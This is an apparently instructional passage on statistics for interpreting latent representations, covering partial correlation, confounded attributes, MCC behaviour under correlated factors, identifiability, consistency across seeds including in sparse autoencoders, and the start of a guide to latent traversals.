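When attributes are correlated, as size and brightness are in galaxies, a dimension that tracks only one of them will usually correlate with the other too.

Suppose that a dimension z correlates with a galaxy's brightness B at 0.9, that brightness correlates with size A at 0.6, and that z contains nothing about size beyond what brightness already reveals. After rescaling all three to a standard deviation of 1, one can write z = 0.9B + e, where the remainder e is unrelated to both attributes. Then

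r(z, A) = 0.9 × r(A, B) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

In a correlation table, 0.54 would look like moderate evidence that the dimension encodes size.

### Partial correlation

To check this, one can regress z on B, regress A on B, and correlate the two sets of residuals. The result is the partial correlation, which measures what remains between z and A after linearly removing B from both. It depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

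r(z, A | B) = [r(z, A) − r(z, B) r(A, B)] / √{[1 − r(z, B)²] [1 − r(A, B)²]}.

In the example, the numerator is 0.54 − 0.54 = 0, so the partial correlation of z with size given brightness is 0. The partial correlation of z with brightness given size is still 0.86, so brightness is the better description of the dimension. If r(z, A) had been 0.70, the partial correlation with size would have been 0.46, and z would have contained information about size that brightness does not.

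The formula also limits which correlations are possible. A partial correlation lies between −1 and 1, so any dimension that correlates with brightness at 0.9 must correlate with size at between 0.19 and 0.89, and a correlation of zero with size is impossible. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of a dimension that records only the shape of a fruit. It still reveals something about colour, because banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow. The paper therefore requires only that the dimension reveal nothing more about colour once the shape is known. A partial correlation of zero is the linear version of that requirement.

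A simulation by Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, shows how badly ordinary correlations can mislead. They generated related variables, scrambled three of them with an invertible neural network, and trained models to recover one of the three, the target. These are the shares of variance that each model's output explained:

| Model | Target | Related variable 1 | Related variable 2 | Average T-MEX score |
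|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Insufficiently trained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Well trained, then deliberately mixed | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The well-trained model recovered only the target, yet its output explained at least 75 per cent of the variance in the other two variables. The output of the deliberately mixed model did contain those two variables but explained less of their variance, presumably because the added amounts partly cancelled the correlation that came with the target. Choosing the model whose output correlated least with the other two variables would therefore have selected the mixed model.

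T-MEX, the score Yao and colleagues propose, does separate them. It tests whether the output is independent of each variable given all the others, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. This extends partial correlation to nonlinear relations, though Yao and colleagues note that the score's reliability depends on the choice of test. At the 5 per cent level, even a perfect output would average up to 0.1 false alarms here, close to the well-trained model's score of 0.12.

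### Where partial correlation misleads

Partial correlation can only control for labelled attributes. If a dimension tracks a galaxy's distance but the labels cover only apparent size and brightness, the dimension may keep a strong partial correlation with apparent size, because distant galaxies look small.

Noisy labels cause a less obvious error. Suppose that the brightness measurements have a reliability of 0.64, meaning that 64 per cent of their variance is true brightness. The correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 with brightness then fall to 0.72 and 0.48, while r(z, A) stays at 0.54. The partial correlation becomes 0.32 instead of 0, which in 500 independent samples is about seven standard errors from zero. Even with a reliability of 0.9 it would be 0.13. If the reliability ρ is known and the errors are independent, a corrected formula removes the bias:

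[ρ r(z, A) − r(z, B*) r(A, B*)] / √{[ρ − r(z, B*)²] [ρ − r(A, B*)²]},

where B* is the noisy measurement. In the example, the numerator returns to zero.

The regressions also remove only the part of z and A that is linear in B. If z and A both rise with the square of B, and B is symmetrical around zero, neither is linearly correlated with B. Controlling for B then changes nothing, although B may account for the whole relation between z and A. Adding B² to the regressions would fix this case.

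Controlling for a consequence of A can create a correlation that did not exist. In the earlier example, the disk light and bulge light of galaxies vary independently, and each correlates with total brightness at 0.71. If z tracks bulge light perfectly, its correlation with disk light is 0, but its partial correlation with disk light given total brightness is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Among galaxies of equal total brightness, more light in the bulge means less in the disk.

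An attribute can affect the image through one of its consequences. In the planet-forming disks that Mahmud and colleagues studied, turbulence blurs the rings. If that blur is the only visible sign of turbulence, controlling for it could remove the entire correlation between turbulence and a dimension that tracks it. No formula identifies which attributes to control for, because the choice depends on what causes what.

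### Mixed groups

Sometimes the confounding attribute is membership of a group. Take equal numbers of spiral and elliptical galaxies, and suppose that within each type a dimension and an attribute are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. If the two types differ by an amount d in their averages on both, pooling them gives

r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

With d = 2, the pooled correlation is 0.5, although the correlation is zero among the spirals and among the ellipticals. The dimension distinguishes the types but does not track the attribute within either type. Pooling can also hide a correlation. If the correlation is −0.5 within each type and the averages differ by 1.41, the pooled correlation is 0.

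The pooled correlation depends on the share of each type in the collection. With d = 2, it is 0.50 when the two groups are the same size and 0.37 when one group makes up 82 per cent of the galaxies, as disk-dominated galaxies did in the data Howie and colleagues started with. They then added copies of the rarer types, which can change a correlation table even if the encoder stays the same.

If the groups have labels, one can compute the correlation within each group, or control for the group by coding it as 0 and 1. Without labels, one has to find the groups first. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) warns that clustering can make the problem worse when a cluster merges several true groups that are related to other attributes.

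### Training on correlated attributes

In the size and brightness examples, the encoder kept the attributes separate, and they appeared mixed only in the table. Training on correlated attributes can also lead the model itself to merge them. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models to find out how often this happens.

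They started from image collections in which the attributes vary independently, among them dSprites and 3D Shapes, and sampled them so that one pair of attributes became correlated. The probability of a combination fell with its distance from a diagonal line:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp[−(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2σ²)],

where α matches the ranges of the two attributes. They used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of the range, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Six VAE variants, each with six settings and five random starts, gave 180 models per condition and 2,880 models trained without labels.

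When object size and viewing angle in 3D Shapes were strongly correlated, the models typically used two dimensions that each encoded both. One changed size and angle together, and the other changed them in opposite directions. In an idealised version where size and angle have a correlation of 0.8, the first dimension would correlate at 0.95 with both attributes, and the second at 0.32 with one and −0.32 with the other. Partial correlation detects this mixing, but it does not measure how much each attribute contributes. Size and angle together determine the first dimension exactly, so its partial correlation with either one, given the other, is 1. Regressing the dimension on both attributes is more informative because it shows that they have equal weights.

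To measure the mixing, Träuble and colleagues trained a model to predict each attribute from the latent dimensions and calculated how much each dimension contributed. They linked each attribute to the dimensions that helped predict it, removed the links from weakest to strongest, and recorded the link strength at which two attributes were no longer connected. For size and angle, this score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew. The median for the other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09.

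The effect was much smaller elsewhere. For horizontal position and orientation in dSprites, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, compared with 0.13 for other pairs. For two joints of a robot arm, it rose from 0.16 to 0.20. A version of the score based on mutual information rose more for the dSprites pair, from 0.14 to 0.34, so the size of the effect depends on the measure.

Standard scores averaged over all attributes showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation. When the team restricted the scores to the two correlated attributes, only the DCI disentanglement score showed the mixing, so reporting only an average over all attributes could easily hide it.

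The VAE's prior helps to explain the result because it treats the latent dimensions as independent. A decoder with one dimension for size and another for angle would therefore generate every combination of the two, including those absent from the training data. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model with such a prior cannot both match the distribution of correlated data exactly and keep one dimension per attribute. The diagonal dimension and the one across it fit the prior better because they are uncorrelated with each other. The proof concerns the best possible fit, which training may not reach, and in practice the models still separated weakly correlated attributes.

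Despite the mixing, one of these models could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that it had never seen. The latent vectors for these new combinations extended the tilted grid formed by the training images' latent vectors, so the model had learned both attributes but placed them on diagonal axes.

That is also why a few labels could correct much of the problem. The team picked the two dimensions most important for the correlated attributes, fitted a linear regression from them to the labels, and replaced the two dimensions with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelked images, fewer than 0.02 per cent of the collection, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, it fell only to 0.15. This method can fail when the two attributes are encoded in more than two dimensions, or when an attribute such as colour has no natural order. For colour and size, a small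 neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16.

The remaining 1,380 models were trained on pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, with no label identifying which one. Many reached a perfect DCI score, even when the pairs followed the correlation.

### Work since 2021

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, required only that every combination of values on two dimensions be possible, rather than that the dimensions be independent. Some combinations can be much rarer than others, as cows on sand are rarer than cows on grass. In experiments with more than 20,000 models, this weaker requirement improved the DCI disentanglement score by up to 61 per cent over standard methods. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also dropped the independence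 assumption. With one, two or three strongly correlated pairs of attributes in 3D Shapes, its DCI score was about 0.80, compared with 0.84 without correlation, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove that tidy latent spaces come at a price when attributes are correlated. Take two attributes that correlate at 0.6 and a latent space that contains both completely. These are the strongest correlations that two latent dimensions can have with their own attributes under different requirements:

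| Requirement | Correlation with own attribute | Correlation with the other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Dimensions uncorrelated with each other | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Each dimension correlates only with its own attribute | 0.80 | 0 |

The last row looks cleanest in a correlation table, but each of its dimensions encodes only the part of one attribute that can't be predicted from the other.

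The face-generating GAN of Pham Van and colleagues, in which the direction for "young" also turned a man into a woman, may show a similar trade-off. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one for heavy make-up and −0.77 with the one for "male". After the team penalised similar directions, both values moved close to zero. Moving along the new direction kept the score for "male" above 0.99, but the score for "young" reached only 0.90 instead of 0.99. These scores come from a single image.

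### The MCC rises with the correlation

Joshi and colleagues derived what happens to the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) when two of three attributes are correlated and the encoder mixes them. Let all three have a standard deviation of 1, let A₂ and A₃ correlate at ρ, and let A₁ be unrelated to both. The encoder is

z₁ = A₁, z₂ = A₂ + εA₃, z₃ = εA₂ + A₃,

with ε between 0 and 1. The covariance of z₂ with A₂ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of z₂ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ, so

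r(z₂, A₂) = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

By symmetry, z₃ has the same correlation with A₃. When the mixing is almost equal, ε is close to 1 and the expression approaches (1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √[(1 + ρ)/2]. Since z₁ contributes a correlation of 1,

MCC ≈ {1 + 2√[(1 + ρ)/2]} / 3.

| Correlation ρ between A₂ and A₃ | r(z₂, A₂) | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

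The encoder is the same in every row. An MCC of 0.97 would normally suggest almost perfect recovery of the attributes, yet z₂ and z₃ each contain nearly equal parts of A₂ and A₃. Yao and colleagues state that the MCC of such a mixture is 1, but the derivation shows that it approaches 1 only as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. The MCC can also be high when the encoder omits an attribute. With ρ = 0.8, an encoder that ignored A₂ and stored A₃ twice would score (1 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.93.

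Joshi and colleagues recommend R² over the MCC when attributes are correlated. R² is better for measuring whether information about the attributes is present, but not for measuring whether each attribute has its own dimension.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that a good score should not change with the correlation between attributes if the encoder stays the same. Almudévar and Ortega disagree when the encoder is imperfect. They argue that the score should rise with the correlation, because when two attributes nearly coincide, a dimension that mixes them still contains mostly information about its main attribute. One of their scores, minimality, measures the share of a dimension's information that concerns that attribute. This is a reasonable way to describe a single dataset, but predicting how the dimension will behave when size and brightness are no longer correlated requires the kind of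 score Joshi and colleagues ask for.

### Attributes tied by a law

Some attributes cannot vary independently of each other. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit in which instruments record the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, and Ohm's law fixes the voltage as V = IR, so only two of the four attributes can vary freely.

Suppose a model's two dimensions equal log V and log R. Since log V = log I + log R, this pair contains the same information as log I and log R. If current and resistance vary independently and their logarithms have equal variance, log V has a correlation of 0.71 with both log I and log R. A researcher who labelled log V and log R would calculate an MCC of 1 and conclude that the model had found the true variables, while one who labelled log I and log R would get 0.85 and conclude that one dimension mixed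 the two attributes. Partial correlation cannot show which labels are the true variables, because log V has no variance left after controlling for log I and log R, and the formula becomes 0/0.

Both descriptions are correct. Joshi and colleagues write that the appropriate level of description "cannot be determined from the representation alone". An engineer who sets the current might prefer a different pair from someone who works with a fixed battery.

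Such laws also make it hard to tell whether an encoder has lost anything. When Joshi and colleagues built encoders that left out an attribute equal to the cube of another, R² stayed near 1, as it should. When the missing attribute depended jointly on two others, R² fell even though the encoder had lost no information, because the regression had failed to learn how the missing attribute depended on the retained ones. A more flexible regression or a larger sample might have avoided the error.

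### What the remedies cost

Partial correlation needs no new examples, but it loses precision as the attributes become more strongly correlated. If A and B correlate at 0.6, 64 per cent of A's variance remains after removing B. At 0.95, less than 10 per cent remains, and estimating the separate effect of A takes about ten times as many examples as with uncorrelated attributes. The remaining variance may also be mostly label noise.

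Comparing galaxies within strata avoids the assumption of linearity. This means sorting them by brightness, dividing them into bands and correlating z with size inside each band. The bands have to be narrow, because brightness still varies within them. In the opening example, with normally distributed data, the correlation that should be zero is still 0.32 with two bands, 0.13 with five and 0.06 with ten. But with a sample of 500, ten bands contain only 50 galaxies each, and controlling for another attribute with ten bands would leave five per group.

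A balanced test set contains every combination of the attributes equally often. The encoder stays fixed and only the examples used to judge it change, so the mixed encoder's MCC would return to 0.80. One can discard examples of the common combinations or give the rare ones more weight. For two yes-or-no attributes that each split the data in half, the costs are:

| Correlation between the attributes | Examples left after discarding | Effective sample after reweighting |
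|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |

Reweighting takes fewer resources, but it relies heavily on a few unusual examples, whose labels may be wrong. Neither method works if a combination of attributes never occurs. Balancing on two broad categories also leaves some correlation within them.

A simulator can supply the missing combinations by setting each attribute independently. This is the cleanest test for attributes the simulator controls, with exact labels and as many examples as the researcher has the resources to generate. But the simulated images may differ from the real ones in ways that affect the encoder, and even a perfect simulator produces combinations unlike anything in the training data. The successful reconstructions in 3D Shapes are encouraging on this point, but those images are very simple. Retraining on the simulated data would remove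 the mismatch, but the researcher would then be examining a different model. Some attributes also can't be set independently because a physical law links them, as Ohm's law links voltage, current and resistance.

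## Repeating the check on retrained models

"Dimension 7 encodes galaxy size" is a statement about one training run. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and, usually, the order of the training examples. Since a dimension's number and sign are arbitrary, a model trained with another seed may encode size in dimension 19, with low values for large galaxies. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) notes that one run may also learn only some of the factors that another run learns. The axes can also rotate, as they did in the airfoil autoencoders, and then no dimension of the new model corresponds to the old dimension 7.

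Averaging correlation tables by dimension number is therefore misleading. Suppose that in every run one of 32 dimensions, in a random position, has a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 with size, and the others have none. Over many runs, the average absolute correlation in each row would be about 0.8/32 = 0.025, even though every model had a clear dimension for size.

### Many latent codes for the same data

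More data would not necessarily make the runs agree. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any model that generates data from two or more independent, continuous latent variables, infinitely many other sets of independent latent variables generate the same distribution of data. Every variable in these other sets depends on all the original ones.

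The proof constructs the alternatives in four steps:

1. Replace each latent value by its percentile, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the axes. Independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, so the cloud looks the same after any rotation.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to return to the original distribution.

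For a galaxy at the 90th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness, step 2 gives 1.28 and 0, a rotation by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and the new percentiles are 82 and 82. A galaxy of median size and brightness stays at 50 and 50, so changing only the size changes both new coordinates. A decoder that first undoes the four steps produces the same pictures with the same frequencies as before.

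The correlation tables would still look very different. If the attributes are evenly spread percentiles, the original code's correlations with them are 1 and 0, while the rotated code's are all 0.69 or −0.69. We cannot tell from the images alone which code is right.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had established the underlying problem in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that, without further structure, infinitely many solutions have independent components, whereas mild assumptions are enough to recover the sources when the mixture is linear. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues mainly added an explicit construction of codes that mix every variable with every other.

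The theorem covers arbitrary data and does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem holds even with infinite data, but that real data and particular models may favour some solutions over others. The diagonal posterior of a VAE, for example, favours some solutions. Relying on the analysis by Rolínek and colleagues, Duan and colleagues argue that VAEs that separate a dataset's factors will tend to find the same axes, apart from order and sign, while those that fail will each mix the factors differently.

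Even if retrained models consistently learn the same axes, those axes may differ from the researcher's labels. Duan and colleagues mention colour, which one can describe by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that always learned one description would score badly against labels for the other.

### The effect of the seed in 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues measured how much the seed matters by training six VAE variants at six regularisation strengths, with 50 seeds for each combination, on seven datasets. They scored the more than 12,000 models on how well single dimensions matched single factors. The choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Variant and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A model with poor settings often outscored one with good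 settings because it had a better seed, so a comparison based on one run per method could easily have ranked the methods in the opposite order.

Good settings also transferred poorly to other datasets. The team chose the settings that scored best on one seed and compared them with a randomly selected model on another seed. On the same dataset and the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the score also changed. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs either.

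Duan and colleagues soon found that agreement between seeds worked better as a label-free measure. They compared each model with others that had the same settings by tabulating the similarities between the two models' dimensions. For each informative dimension, their score squares the largest similarity and divides it by the sum of the similarities in its row or column. A dimension with similarities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 contributes 0.81, while one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0 contributes 0.25. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, this score ranked models about as well as scores that use the true factors. The ranking works only if runs that separate the factors poorly also disagree with each other, which the theory makes plausible for VAEs but not for every kind of model.

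### Assumptions that fix the axes

A model is identifiable if the data and some added assumptions determine its latent variables, usually up to order and scale. Each known way of making a model identifiable adds information that rotating the latent variables would disturb.

Time and auxiliary labels work because they split the data into contexts. Suppose two independent latent variables both have a variance of 1, so that rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them uncorrelated. If the variance of the first rises to 4 in some stretches of a video, the rotated pair will correlate at 0.6 in those stretches, so the rotation can be detected. Sandilya and colleagues apply this principle to a diffusion model without changing its weights. They prove that coordinates learned on top of the model can match the true state variables up to order and a one-to-one rescaling, provided that each variable's behaviour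 changes enough between contexts. They warn that the coordinates may mix the true variables when the conditions hold only approximately, as may have happened with the falling objects.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five concepts. Their autoencoder represents the difference between the two texts' embeddings with as few active dimensions as possible, and it doesn't need labels for which concepts changed. Rotated axes would need more dimensions to describe the same changes, so the sparsest solution recovers the concepts up to order and scale. The proof assumes that the language model encodes concepts linearly and that no two concepts always change together.

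One can also restrict the decoder. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the decoder nearly preserves small distances, separately trained models have nearly the same latent space up to a rotation or reflection. Ordinary linear ICA can then remove the rotation. The bound on the error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where 1 + L limits how much the decoder stretches or shrinks distances locally. The square root is already 0.14 when L is 0.01, so the guarantee weakens quickly. On several benchmarks, ICA applied to a plain autoencoder separated factors about as well as some of the best specialised models. The method may suit plain autoencoders better than VAEs, because ICA needs latent values that are not normally distributed and a VAE's prior pushes them towards the normal distribution.

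All these guarantees depend on assumptions that may be wrong. In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine the common assumption that different parts of an observation are independent once the latent variables are known. In chest X-rays, how deeply the patient breathes in affects several regions of the image and may depend on the disease, so those regions remain related even when the disease state is known. They prove that a small enough violation does no harm, and that beyond this point the error is bounded, with a bound that grows with the violation. These results concern the latent space as a whole, in which the variables may still be mixed. Li and colleagues recover individual variables only when the violation is small and further assumptions hold, so the guarantee for the whole space does not justify reading a correlation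 table row by row.

### Matching dimensions across runs

Since a researcher can rarely verify such assumptions, it is worth measuring how much the table changes between runs:

1. Train at least five models that differ only in the seed, and keep all of them.
2. Run the same test examples through every encoder, record the posterior means and set aside the passive dimensions.
3. Correlate every dimension of one run with every dimension of another across the examples. Pair them with the Hungarian algorithm, discard pairs whose absolute correlation falls below a threshold chosen in advance, and reverse signs where necessary.
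4. Put the rows of the correlation tables in the matched order and compare the whole tables.
5. For every entry, report the range across runs and the number of runs without a match. Add the joint R² for each attribute.

Step 3 should not use the labels, because picking the dimension that correlates best with size in each run would make the runs look more consistent than they are.

These invented results show what can emerge when one looks for dimension 7 of the first run in four others:

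| Run | Matched dimension | Correlation with dimension 7 of run 1 | Correlation with size | Joint R² for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 19 (sign reversed) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 28 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 5 | none | – | – | 0.72 |

The models encode size equally well in all five runs (last column), but only three of them have a dimension that mostly follows it.

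Regressing each dimension of run 5 on all the dimensions of run 1 can show what happened in run 5. If R² is close to 1 although the one-to-one matches are weak, the two runs have learned the same space with different axes. For example, after a 45-degree rotation the best match would be only 0.71, but R² would be 1. This test would suit the 25 trainings of the galaxy model by Howie and colleagues, because those trainings spread size over many dimensions.

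Five runs can reveal that a result is unstable, but five successes don't prove that it is stable. If only 55 per cent of all possible runs had a dimension for size, all five would still have one about 5 per cent of the time. Ten successes out of ten would be equally likely if 74 per cent of all possible runs had one.

### A greedy alternative

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, automate the matching with a method they call a greedy alignment strategy. It uses a table for each run that records how strongly each latent dimension is associated with each feature of the data. The method first divides each run's dimensions into an informative and an uninformative group by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. This was easy in one model of handwritten digits, where seven dimensions had an average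 divergence of about 8 and the other eight had an average of about 0.003.

The researcher uses the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference. For every other run, they correlate the rows of its table with those of the reference and pair them greedily until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold. They match the leftover dimensions at random, then average the aligned tables, usually over ten runs.

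Greedy pairing can miss the best overall assignment, as the earlier galaxy example showed. Lang and colleagues reply that the Hungarian algorithm would not replace their other steps, because applying it to all dimensions would force matches between uninformative ones. That is a good reason to filter the dimensions first, but one can still use the Hungarian algorithm to match the rest.

Comparing table rows is a more serious limitation. A row is a detailed profile when the features are thousands of pixels, but a table with three attributes has only three numbers per row. Two unrelated rows of three normally distributed numbers correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven. The procedure also aligns the same tables that it then averages, which makes them look more alike. Correlating the latent values across examples, as in step 3 above, avoids both problems. With either method, the spread should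 be reported with the average, because an average of 0.4 could come from ten runs at 0.4 or from five at 0.8 and five at 0.

### Consistency in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models face the same problem with thousands of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should produce equivalent features in independent runs, and that papers should routinely report whether they do. If the features differ between runs, researchers have to interpret them again after every training run, and any explanation built on them is hard to replicate.

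They measure consistency with an MCC between two runs, using the cosine similarity between the features' directions in the language model's activation space instead of a correlation. For TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features, the MCC was 0.80 on the small language model Pythia-160M. The team had chosen the settings that gave the highest consistency, so this figure is favourable. Similarity also varied widely with how often a feature was active, from a mean of 0.51 between the rarest features and their matches to 0.96 for the most frequent.

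Some researchers regard SAE features as merely a useful decomposition, which need not be the same in every training run. Song and colleagues accept this for exploratory work but not for claims about causes or safety. That distinction seems sensible, although their own simulations show that features that differ between runs may still be correct. When an SAE had 160 features for 80 true ones, its MCC was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because several learned features could match one true feature. Part of the gap arises because the first score averages over the 80 best-matched features and the second over all 160.

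In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. In their main setting, about 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off.

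The unstable features could not be reliably reproduced individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. This is the rotation problem, confined to one part of the space. The team reproduced it in a simulation by placing 20 of 100 true features in a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

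Checking consistency also revealed a failure that automatic interpretation missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still receive high interpretability scores, but few recurred across seeds.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than the standard design, while Gerasimov and colleagues found the standard design far more stable, though worse at reconstruction. The two studies used different language models and training recipes, so neither ranking should be treated as general. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of stable features fell as more features were active at once, from about 64 per cent with 64 active to 56 per cent with 128 and almost none with 256. The same work predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable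 feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone. This could save some retraining when resources are short.

### Runs that agree for the wrong reason

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the process that generated the data. A straight-line model of a curved relation has only the first property. With enough data, every fit gives the same line, but that line doesn't match the curve.

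Retrained models can agree in this way because they share an architecture, a loss and a set of training images in which large galaxies are usually bright. If that combination favours a dimension that mixes size with brightness, every seed may produce it. The diagonal dimensions that Träuble and colleagues found for object size and viewing angle were similar, so a stable correlation with size would not have been evidence of a dimension for size alone.

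Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 SAEs on the same data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. Their results show how consistently features reappear when those weights change, and may overstate how well the features would hold up under other changes. A researcher can make the test harder by training each model on a different random subset of the data, or by changing the number of latent dimensions or the architecture. None of these changes removes a confounder that is present throughout the data.

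### Recomputing the table on other data

Data from another source can help show which attribute a dimension follows, if the attributes are related differently there. The researcher keeps the encoder fixed, runs the new examples through it and computes the same table. In the earlier example, a dimension that encoded only brightness correlated with size at 0.54 because size and brightness correlated at 0.6. If they correlate at only 0.2 in the second source, and the dimension follows brightness as closely as before, its correlation with size will fall to 0.18. A dimension that followed size would keep its correlation with size. A second source with the same correlation of 0.6 would not distinguish the two cases, so the researcher should compare the correlations among the attributes before choosing the new data.

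The correlation can be lower in the new data even when the relation has not changed. For example, if the dimension correlates with size at 0.80 and the new galaxies vary half as much in size, the correlation drops to 0.55 even though the encoder responds to size as before. The slope of a regression of the dimension on size would stay the same, so the comparison should include the slope too.

The encoder may also respond to the source of the data. Images from another telescope can differ in blur and noise, and biological images can differ because of batch effects, the technical differences between rounds of an experiment. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the latent space of a large model of cell images and separated batch effects from biological variation, which substantially improved how well the results generalised. Adding the source as an attribute in the correlation table is a simple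 precaution. If a dimension correlates strongly with the source, it may have correlated with a biological property because that property was more common in some batches.

Retraining on the second source tests whether the method learns a size dimension again from other images, whereas running the fixed encoder on that source tests whether the original dimension still tracks size. If the fixed encoder fails but the retrained models succeed, the encoder probably failed because the new images were unlike its training images, and the original table remains valid only for the original source.

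## Changing a dimension and measuring the output

A dimension may correlate with galaxy size in every retrained model and on every new set of images, and still have no effect on the size of the galaxies the decoder generates. To test for an effect, a researcher has to change something and measure the result. There are two ways to do this, and they test different claims.

One experiment changes the input by using a simulator to enlarge a galaxy while keeping its brightness and shape the same. The researcher then encodes both versions and compares their latent values. If a dimension changes, the encoder responds to size itself, which supports the claim that the model encodes size. A dimension that tracks only brightness would not change, even though it correlated with size at 0.54 in the earlier example. Without a simulator, a researcher can sometimes edit a real example, such as by changing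 the tense of a sentence, but the edit must leave everything else the same.

The other experiment changes a latent value, decodes the vector and measures the attribute in the output. This tests the claim that the model uses the dimension to produce the attribute. Success in one experiment doesn't guarantee success in the other, because the encoder may record an attribute such as size on a dimension that doesn't affect the decoder's output. The weaker claim that the dimension and the attribute vary together needs only the correlation table.

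In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both experiments on models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models produce a series of vectors meant to replace written reasoning. Changing the image and the question had little effect on the vectors, which were very similar across 100 varied test questions. Replacing every vector in one model with the same fixed one changed accuracy on three benchmarks by 1 per cent or less, so the vectors had little influence on its answers.

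### How a correlation and an effect can differ

Moving one dimension through a range of values and decoding each result is known as a traversal. A short calculation shows when a traversal will agree with the correlation table. Rescale the latent dimensions and the attribute to a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the attribute in the decoded output is

a = g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_m z_m,

where gⱼ is the effect of raising dimension j by one standard deviation. Taking the covariance of both sides with zⱼ gives

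rⱼ = gⱼ + Σ_{k≠j} cⱼₖ gₖ,

where cⱼₖ is the correlation between dimensions j and k. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, each correlation equals the corresponding effect and the traversal only confirms the table. But suppose that one dimension sets size completely and a second correlates with it at 0.6. The second will correlate with size at 0.6 and have no effect on it.

The calculation also assumes that the output reproduces the labelled attribute. If the decoder draws every galaxy at the same size, all the effects on size are zero, however strongly the latent values correlate with the input labels. Nonlinear relations can also make the effects and correlations disagree. For example, changing one dimension may alter a galaxy's size only when another dimension is high.

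### A measured traversal

A traversal that can support a claim about the decoder goes as follows:

1. Encode a few thousand real examples and find the range of each dimension's posterior means. Choose about five values between the 5th and 95th percentiles.
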